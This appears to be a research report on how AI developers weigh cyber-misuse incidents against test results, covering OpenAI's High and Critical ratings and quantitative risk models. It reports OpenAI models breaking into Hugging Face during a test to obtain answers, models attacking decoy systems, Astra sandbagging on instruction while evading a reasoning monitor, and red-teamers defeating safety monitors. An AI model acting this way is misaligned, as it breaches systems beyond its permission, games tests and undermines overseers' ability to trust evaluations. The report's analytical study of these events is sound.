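If AI did less in the campaigns than the reports claimed, the gap between test results and real use is smaller. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that several experts thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated Claude's autonomy and played down the human role. But the article also says that AI probably did 80 to 90% of the work. Its main objection is that the attack still needed vital human input, and Anthropic had itself said that people made the most important decisions.

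Uplift depends heavily on how much of the work people did. Anthropic estimated that they contributed 10 to 20% of the effort. If Claude's work replaced an equal amount of human work, each hour of human effort achieved what would have taken five to ten hours without AI. If people had contributed half the effort, each hour would have achieved what would otherwise have taken only two. But even then, Claude would have done half the work of a campaign against about 30 organisations, which would be hard to reconcile with the belief that AI gave attackers only modest help.

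The evidence is better for a later case. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that Amazon's investigators found an attacker's control panel exposed on the internet. The panel contained the AI agents' instructions and a history of their actions, so Amazon could see much of the division of labour directly. Exaggeration is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because AI agents have clearly carried out this kind of work, though this case does not verify Anthropic's figure for 2025.

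### Cheaper old attacks or new ones

CSIS argues that fears of AI-made zero-days and autonomous attacks distract from how AI already makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible. If that is right, tests of whether a model can do something new will miss much of the harm, and modest results on them would be unsurprising.

CSIS draws on several companies' data. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most used existing methods. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI. More clicks need not lead to more break-ins, and phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's data did not rise. CrowdStrike also concluded that a Russian group's malware with a built-in AI model was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

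On this account, AI most helps groups of middling ability. Less skilled criminals often can't recognise a model's mistakes, and the best state hackers already had most of the abilities that AI offers. Groups in between know enough to check the output, but used to lack the staff for large operations. CSIS's example is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. A single capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to study hundreds of servers and develop exploits faster, but directed every stage of the intrusion. Anthropic took a similar view in September 2026, writing that AI's ability to speed up every stage of an attack was a more pronounced risk than its ability to develop exploits at scale.

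Later cases have weakened one part of CSIS's analysis, which it wrote after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The AI-made zero-day exploit that Google reported in May was only a limited counterexample. It had no known victims, and the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

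The case that Amazon published in November is a stronger reply. An operator chose the targets and the goal, and AI agents selected the methods. The Hacker News reports that over about 48 hours in September, the agents found an unknown flaw in medical-imaging software and used it to take full control of a university server. They first exploited the flaw successfully in roughly 11 minutes, but gained full control in a later session. Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China but has not established that a government was involved.

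The agents' success is weak evidence of how they would perform against hardened targets, because the software runs without a login by default. Amazon believes the operator got into a second university in the same way but has not confirmed it. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the software is a specialised research tool. The case meets Amazon's capability threshold only if a flaw in such a tool counts as high-value, and it falls far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

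A few cases show that AI-made zero-days exist, but they do not refute CSIS's claim that attackers were not yet producing them at scale. There are also signs of change beyond individual incidents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover.

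Cheaper old attacks and new ones also overlap. Skilled people could always have searched obscure software for flaws, but it was seldom worth their time. Once the search takes little effort, neglected software becomes a reasonable target, and an old activity turns up new flaws. One threshold in Jackson and colleagues' list does measure cost. Magic, a developer of AI for programming, included the point at which its model makes finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. That threshold would not cover a model that only made known methods of attacking ordinary companies ten times cheaper.

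### How far the two kinds of evidence conflict

A failed test would directly contradict a successful campaign only if both involved the same model, similar targets, a similar scaffold and the same amount of human help. No published pair of results meets those conditions. For example, GPT-5, working without human help, failed a test on an emulated network in the same summer that a criminal used Claude to extort real organisations.

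Even OpenAI's statement of April 2025 still holds under the company's own definition of severe harm, because none of the reported campaigns came close to meeting it. The campaigns do contradict the broader conclusion, which many readers could have drawn from the low scores, that models below the threshold would be of little practical use to attackers. Jackson and colleagues had criticised the reasoning behind such conclusions in January 2026, writing that many thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have only weak links to empirical evidence.

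The wording of the thresholds explains most of the gap between the campaigns and developers' verdicts. Scaffolds, human help and the number of targets probably explain most of the gap between the campaigns and the test scores, with newer models becoming more important from late 2025. This ranking is a judgement, because the explanations overlap and nobody has measured them separately. A developer could start to separate them by testing the same model alone, then in an attacker's scaffold, then with a skilled operator who may step in a few times per target.

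## How developers decided that a cyber threshold had been reached

Throughout 2025, while Anthropic and Google were reporting the first campaigns that used AI, OpenAI rated its models below its High cyber threshold. It first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026 and declared another model Critical about seven months later. OpenAI relied on tests for both decisions and published its reasons.

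### GPT-5.3-Codex and the three required skills

Incidents helped OpenAI decide what to test. Its High threshold covers two routes to severe harm, which are whole operations and the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The company reviewed past attacks that had caused severe harm by either route and found that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced exploits that work in practice, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It used professional-level security puzzles to test for finding exploits, its own cyber range for attacks from start to finish, and CVE-Bench for consistency.

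OpenAI set a "canary threshold", or warning score, for each test. If a model falls short on any of the three, OpenAI reasons that the model lacks a skill that severe attacks require, and rules out the High level. A model that passes all three may still lack something the tests don't measure, such as the ability to cope with active defenders, so OpenAI calls passing "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

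As a precaution, OpenAI treats a model as High whenever it cannot rule out that the model is High. Safeguards are therefore compulsory for a model that passes all three tests, even though passing does not prove that the model has reached the threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three canary thresholds. OpenAI treated it as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level. Earlier models had each missed at least one threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, fell short on consistency. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership had reviewed the earlier models' results and kept those models below High.

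Outsiders can't easily check that last judgement. OpenAI did not publish the canary scores, and on CVE-Bench GPT-5.2-Codex was only about three successes behind GPT-5.3-Codex. If the cut-off lay between those two scores, a few attempts decided whether a model passed. The models differed much more on the cyber range. OpenAI also treated success on the range as a sign of consistency, so it may have given those results more weight.

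The rule also depends on the claim that severe attacks always require all three skills. Past severe incidents are a suitable test of that claim, because a single one that did not require all three would refute it. But OpenAI has not said which incidents it reviewed or how many. If it reviewed ten, chosen at random from all severe attacks, and all ten required the three skills, up to about a quarter of severe attacks could still be exceptions, at 95% confidence.

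A more serious problem is that a model may not have to supply everything the review shows attackers needed. A skilled group could use a model to find flaws and do the rest itself. In the campaigns of 2025, people and scaffolds made up for what the model could not do. The second route to High covers a model that automates only the discovery and exploitation of flaws, yet under OpenAI's rule such a model would stay below High if it failed the cyber range. The rule is therefore much less cautious about models that fail one test than about models that pass them all.

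Outside testers gave mixed evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex. The model failed Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but that could not rule out the High level because the benchmark was not one of the three required tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open and proprietary software, and saw it still making progress after tens of hours of work.

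### What the High rating required

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored its conversations automatically and tracked suspicious behaviour for each account. It also asked people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity.

These safeguards had known gaps. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the main monitor. They found six methods that worked on every sample request, and 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor missed prohibited content. AISI developed its own method in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, mainly because such methods are hard to discover and because it could detect and ban people who used them.

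The first use of the rule also exposed an ambiguity. The framework could be read as requiring safeguards whenever OpenAI used a High cyber model internally. OpenAI said it had meant only models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for long periods without supervision. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for that ability, and concluded from weaker evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had not yet shown it. The distinction mattered five months later, when an accident happened inside OpenAI before any outside user was involved.

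### The accident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's answers. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

This was an accident, not misuse. Nobody had asked the models to attack a real company, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI, in its technical investigation, described the accident as a failure of alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) as much as of security. The behaviour behind the accident had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier.

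The accident is unusual evidence because the target was a real company with its own security team, as in a misuse case, but no human was directing the models, as in a test. OpenAI concluded that the abilities it had seen in tests do apply in real settings. The accident is weaker evidence of what criminals could do, because they would face the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products used at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. The accident also does not show that the models could avoid detection, because Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the activity.

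It mainly affected how OpenAI trains and tests models. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed this work in stages. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

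OpenAI also introduced lasting requirements. Researchers must now isolate risky work so that no single security failure can give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. Automated monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

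It is hard to say how many of these changes the accident caused, because OpenAI received worrying test results for another model, Astra, within weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it paused training after the accident to secure its training systems. The accident probably prompted the pause, and Astra's results then raised the standard for resuming work. Fortune describes the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns.

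OpenAI did not raise its rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the accident. It still described the model as High and not Critical on 7 August, and again in late September. One possible reason is that several models were involved, so the break-in does not show what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without the stronger prototype. OpenAI had promised to take its completed review to the Safety Advisory Group, but it has not explained how the break-in affected its view of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities.

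After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which had not been involved in the accident. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts. OpenAI applied the same precautionary rule it had used in February, one level higher, but this time it did not publish a list of required skills or say that it had set a canary threshold for each.

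OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the White House about the delay. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

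On 1 September OpenAI dropped the precautionary wording and said it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence. OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind the High rating, the security puzzles and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated. It replaced them with harder benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can find flaws in real software or turn known flaws into working exploits. The table combines results from OpenAI and Irregular.

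| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent flaws in the same component | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in 869 challenges | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in browser components | 79.1% | 85.4% |
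| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Attack 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out ten multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

#### The fresh test

OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench because the model's training data might have included the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one. OpenAI therefore built the second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

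Astra's drop from 100% to 39% may overstate contamination, because the two tests count success differently. The original test gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, and partial credit for progress. The new version seems to report the average success rate over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. A model that succeeds in 39% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.61^5).

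Repeated attempts on the same flaw are not really independent, and OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. Astra would therefore probably score below 92% under the original method. Even so, the different counting method could explain much of the drop.

The fresh test is more useful for comparing the two models. Astra's 39% is about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's headline score of 5.5%, but the older model had been hitting a limit on the number of steps it could take. With looser limits it scored 11.5%, and Astra's score is about 3.4 times that. This is still a large improvement, though 20 flaws in a single browser component are a narrow basis for judging skill across many systems. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have learned about from published descriptions.

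#### The expert-led assessments

Most of these benchmarks start from a known flaw, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents working on parts of the task).

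Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Both attacks relied on previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the software's makers.

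This is the most direct evidence that Astra can develop zero-day exploits "without human intervention", as the threshold requires. The experts helped a little by noticing the missing protections, but an attacker would probably have found the same problem when the attack failed against the public release.

The evidence less clearly covers "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular reported further zero-days in mobile devices and widely used software, including a database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its Elite tier.

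The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, and the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular predicted how difficult each challenge would be, and its predictions were not very reliable, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. Astra's seven failures on Elite challenges are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 35%. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how many systems count as "many", which the company has not specified.

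The evidence also mainly concerns one of the two routes to Critical, developing zero-day exploits. The other route requires novel strategies against hardened targets. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, but neither company described Astra's methods as novel strategies. The weaker evidence for this second route did not affect the rating, because either route is enough.

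### Release two days later

OpenAI declared Astra Critical and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were strong enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The rating therefore delayed the release and restricted what users could do, but the framework did not require OpenAI to withhold the model.

The public version of Astra refuses advanced security work, such as writing an exploit to show that a flaw is real. Defenders vetted by OpenAI can apply for fewer restrictions through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for demonstration exploits with that access and 2.4% without it.

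Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get past its refusals on cyber topics, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no way around the safeguards that was severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI found new ways around them in its own searches and added protections against these.

The July accident influenced these safety checks. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test in which the accident had happened and added decoy systems that a model was supposed to leave alone. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This result measures a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, so it was relevant to the safeguards but not to the Critical rating. OpenAI later warned that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable, partly because models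 sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

Another finding could weaken the "cannot rule out" rule, which treats a failed test as evidence that a model lacks a skill. That is only reasonable if the model tried. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

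Astra's deliberate underperformance does not cast doubt on its Critical rating, because underperformance cannot explain high scores. Astra also underperformed only when instructed to. But if a later model of this kind fails a required test, OpenAI will have less reason to conclude that the model lacks the skill. This problem would matter most for models rated just below a threshold.

OpenAI gave the rest of the model family a lower rating. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models that it treated as High and released with the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 generation.

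### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so the company took similar precautions without declaring that any model had crossed one. It restricted access to its Mythos models and added cyber safeguards to its more widely released models. OpenAI, which compared its own models with Anthropic's, describes Mythos as the Fable model with fewer safeguards. Both companies therefore offer the public a restricted version of a powerful model and reserve more of its cyber abilities for selected users.

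A model without a rating is not necessarily weaker than one rated High. In one of OpenAI's comparisons, the Mythos version of Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol High, while Anthropic's policy has no equivalent label. A single benchmark cannot establish that the two models are equally dangerous.

Anthropic's approach lets the company restrict a model as soon as it is worried, without first deciding whether the evidence satisfies a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". But outsiders have no stated threshold to check the decision against, so they cannot tell what result would have led Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone, or whether it will hold the next model to the same standard.

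In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber risk but not the main one, Cyber uplift level 1. Like OpenAI's canary thresholds, the alert threshold gives a warning before there is proof. But OpenAI treats a model that passes all of its canary thresholds as if it had reached High, whereas a Google model that passes the alert threshold officially remains below the main level while the company assesses it more closely. Readers who compare only the published ratings could therefore conclude that OpenAI's model is more dangerous when the two companies have just handled uncertainty differently.

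### Whether misuse has moved a rating

No developer is known to have said publicly that evidence of misuse raised or lowered a model's cyber rating. In February 2026, OpenAI used past incidents to choose which skills to test, but it did not mention the AI-assisted campaigns of 2025 as a reason for the High rating. Its assessment of Astra's cyber abilities cites benchmarks and experts' findings but no cases of misuse.

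This is partly because the evidence and the thresholds come from different companies. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of intrusions that used its models, but its main policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, but the best-documented campaigns mostly involved Claude. OpenAI could learn from them what a model of roughly similar ability might do for an attacker, but not what its own models had done.

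Evidence of misuse becomes available only after OpenAI has rated and released a model, but it could still show that the rating was too low or that a similar successor should be rated higher.

Developers use misuse evidence when they design safeguards. OpenAI tests its monitors partly on real conversations, including some that its investigators chose because the monitors should catch them. Google also considers past incidents. At both companies, tests determine which level a model has reached, and evidence of misuse helps determine how well the company must protect it.

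OpenAI's precautionary rule does not require this division. It depends only on whether the company can rule out that a model has reached a level, and a well-documented misuse campaign could create enough doubt even if the model had failed one of the three tests. OpenAI has said that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed earlier models' scores "alongside other relevant evidence", but has not said what that evidence was, so misuse may have influenced some decisions without OpenAI disclosing it.

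## Risk models that combine test scores and incident data

A developer needs a common unit to weigh test scores and misuse campaigns together. Several researchers have proposed expected harm, which is the average damage per year. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the damage from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A threshold could then limit harm directly. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards if releasing a model would increase the expected damage from cybercrime by more than $100 million a year.

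*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. Other industries already use risk thresholds. US aviation guidance, for instance, says failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. Google's cyber threshold also refers to "additional expected harm", but gives no number.

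Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, partly because a company that has set a limit in advance will find it harder to justify accepting more risk later. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

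### The basic calculation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for making the estimates. They divide cybercrime into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method of attack, and apply the same formula to each:

Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

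Analysts do the calculation once for a world without AI and once for a world in which attackers use a given model. The difference between the two results is the harm attributable to AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $140 million |

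AI adds $90 million. Doubling the number of attempts alone would add $50 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $20 million. The remaining $20 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often.

Crime surveys and incident records mainly inform the column without AI, because they help show how many groups exist, how often they attack and what victims lose. Tests mainly inform the chance of success with AI. They also show how fast and cheaply a model works, which affects how many attempts a group could make. The number it will make depends on its aims, its staff and its earnings per victim, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement to estimate it. Murray and colleagues considered using incident reports to estimate the effect of AI as well, but found too few. They also noted that reports about older models may be of little use for assessing new ones.

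If the number of attempts with AI is the least certain input, the answer changes considerably.

| Attempts per group with AI | Expected harm with AI | Harm attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $70 million | $20 million |
| 20 | $140 million | $90 million |
| 22 | $154 million | $104 million |
| 40 | $280 million | $230 million |

Under a limit of $100 million, the model is acceptable at 20 attempts and unacceptable at 22, and no analyst could know the number of attempts that precisely. The number of groups may change too. If AI drew in 50 more groups, each making 20 attempts, the harm attributable to AI would be $160 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers.

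### From a benchmark score to a real attack

To use the formula, analysts have to convert a benchmark score into a chance of success in real attacks. Murray and colleagues rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each chosen task, they ask experts to imagine a model that solves it and all easier tasks more than 90% of the time, but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a given type of criminal group would be to complete a given step of an attack with that model.

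Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. Analysts draw a curve through the results so they can use a later model's score to look up an estimate without asking the experts again. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and runs the formula on each set, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. This gives a range of possible levels of harm and their probabilities.

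*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by largely the same team, applies this procedure to nine scenarios. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine experts each had to make 50 estimates. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, and their disagreement about those quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Part of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attempts has no such limit. Even so, the experts were least certain about the inputs on which tests provide the least information.

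Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. They could compare the simulated experts with real ones only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers found that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. That result is based mostly on the simulated experts' estimates, and the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

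Murray and colleagues also tested whether a human reviewer would notice mistakes. They gave one expert twelve probabilities for a scenario without AI, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and he could not have caught an error that experts in general share.

### A common threshold for several developers

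Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this approach to propose a minimum threshold for all developers. They took the formula and the criteria for choosing tests from Murray and colleagues. Following Koessler and colleagues, they treated the result as a guide to setting capability thresholds, not as a rule for releasing models.

Anterola and colleagues started with an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines British and American surveys of victims with figures for security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they treated as a lower bound. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack in five tiers of attacker skill, then estimated how much damage a model as capable as Anthropic's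 Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it.

| Tier | Typical attacks | Harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and basic malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against smaller companies | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| 4 | Zero-day and supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
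| 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues took only the $500 billion total from an outside source. They chose the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss for each type of attack so that together they would produce that total. They also chose the number of attempts that AI would add, without using counts from misuse reports. They call all of these chosen values illustrative.

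#### How much the test score matters

Only tier 3 of the calculation uses a test score. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, so Anterola and colleagues assume that 60% of AI-enabled attacks on large companies succeed. For ransomware, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more with it. At a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, the extra attempts would cause $12 billion of harm a year.

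This method is much cruder than asking experts because it treats ten attempts on a cyber range without active defenders as if they were real attacks. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the chance of success by multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. They describe the sevenfold gap between the two results as an open question. Using 8.4% for all of tier 3 would reduce its contribution from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion.

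The total changes so little because 73% of it comes from tiers 1 and 2, which use no test scores. Anterola and colleagues calculate that an AI model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion. The risk model therefore depends far more on assumptions about ordinary fraud than on the ability the test measures.

Another assumption affects the total more than the test does. The formula accounts for AI improving existing attacks, but the table counts only additional attacks. In the invented example, this method would give $70 million, because it omits the $20 million from the groups' original ten attempts succeeding more often. If existing attackers in the first three tiers succeeded as often as the new AI-enabled attempts, the total would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

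AI also helps defenders, which Anterola and colleagues leave out of their main estimate. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm in tiers 1 and 2, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of that harm.

#### Access and the $1 billion reference

Anterola and colleagues then adjust the total for how a developer releases the model. They assume that harm would double to $135.8 billion if anyone could download the model, fall to $39.3 billion with ordinary safeguards, and fall to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers had access. They compare these figures with the $1 billion in damage that California uses to define a catastrophic risk. To keep harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with unrestricted public use. No measurements support the figures for each type of release,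 so Anterola and colleagues present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

Anterola and colleagues make one strong claim, that the added annual damage from unrestricted public access would exceed California's $1 billion figure even if worldwide cybercrime damage is only $100 billion. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if worldwide damage is $500 billion, any model that increased it by more than 0.2% would exceed $1 billion. California's figure also applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

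#### The proposed threshold

The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on these calculations. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete The Last Ones from start to finish even once, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Higher levels would cover finding flaws autonomously and breaking into hardened targets. They argue that going from no completions to some is a real change in ability, and that companies would find it harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%.

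Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore rises with the number of attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. They would have testers fix the number of attempts in advance, but they do not propose a number.

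In April 2026 the threshold would have covered both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the range in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. A shared test would have made the two decisions comparable, but it would be less useful for ranking the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved a harder range in every completed run. Anterola and colleagues note that nobody yet has the power to enforce a common threshold or make companies submit to the necessary audits.

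### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues (January 2026) wanted a risk model that analysts could update with each new test result or incident. They objected to treating a threshold as a strict yes or no, and to comparing new AI models only with earlier ones, which can make a steady increase in danger look acceptable. They noted that OpenAI had once considered a more measurable standard. A 2023 trial version of its framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this standard.

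One proposed method is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with a set of possible states and a probability for each state. The links show how the state of one variable changes the probabilities of another. For example, suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. They also estimate that employees will open 20% of the messages if it does and 8% if it doesn't. The expected share opened is then 11.6% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 8%).

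The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-level models would pass, but only 20% of others. The chance that it is expert-level rises from 30% to 66%, or 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), and the expected share of messages opened rises to about 16%. A full network would update every connected variable, including estimates of losses. Analysts can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes, or change one input at a time to see which matters most.

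SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' work, had already used simple Bayesian networks to combine experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues cite that work and want to include more kinds of evidence, such as crime trends, the quality of defences and the price of criminal services. Like Koessler and colleagues, they want thresholds to refer to harm.

They illustrate the method with phishing. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system, compared with 54% for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. An industry group also counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. That rise is poor evidence of AI's effect, because the comparison starts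 before chatbots were widely available.

Jackson and colleagues sort such findings into variables and draw a small network that ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. They do not calculate a probability for that outcome or set a numerical limit. Their sample threshold, adapted from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is crossed when a model changes attackers' methods so much that defences cannot keep up, or causes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They admit that this shares some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' thresholds, and say their contribution is the method. But they also found no standard way to turn a test result into a probability, the step their method most depends on.

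### Biased data, rare losses and false precision

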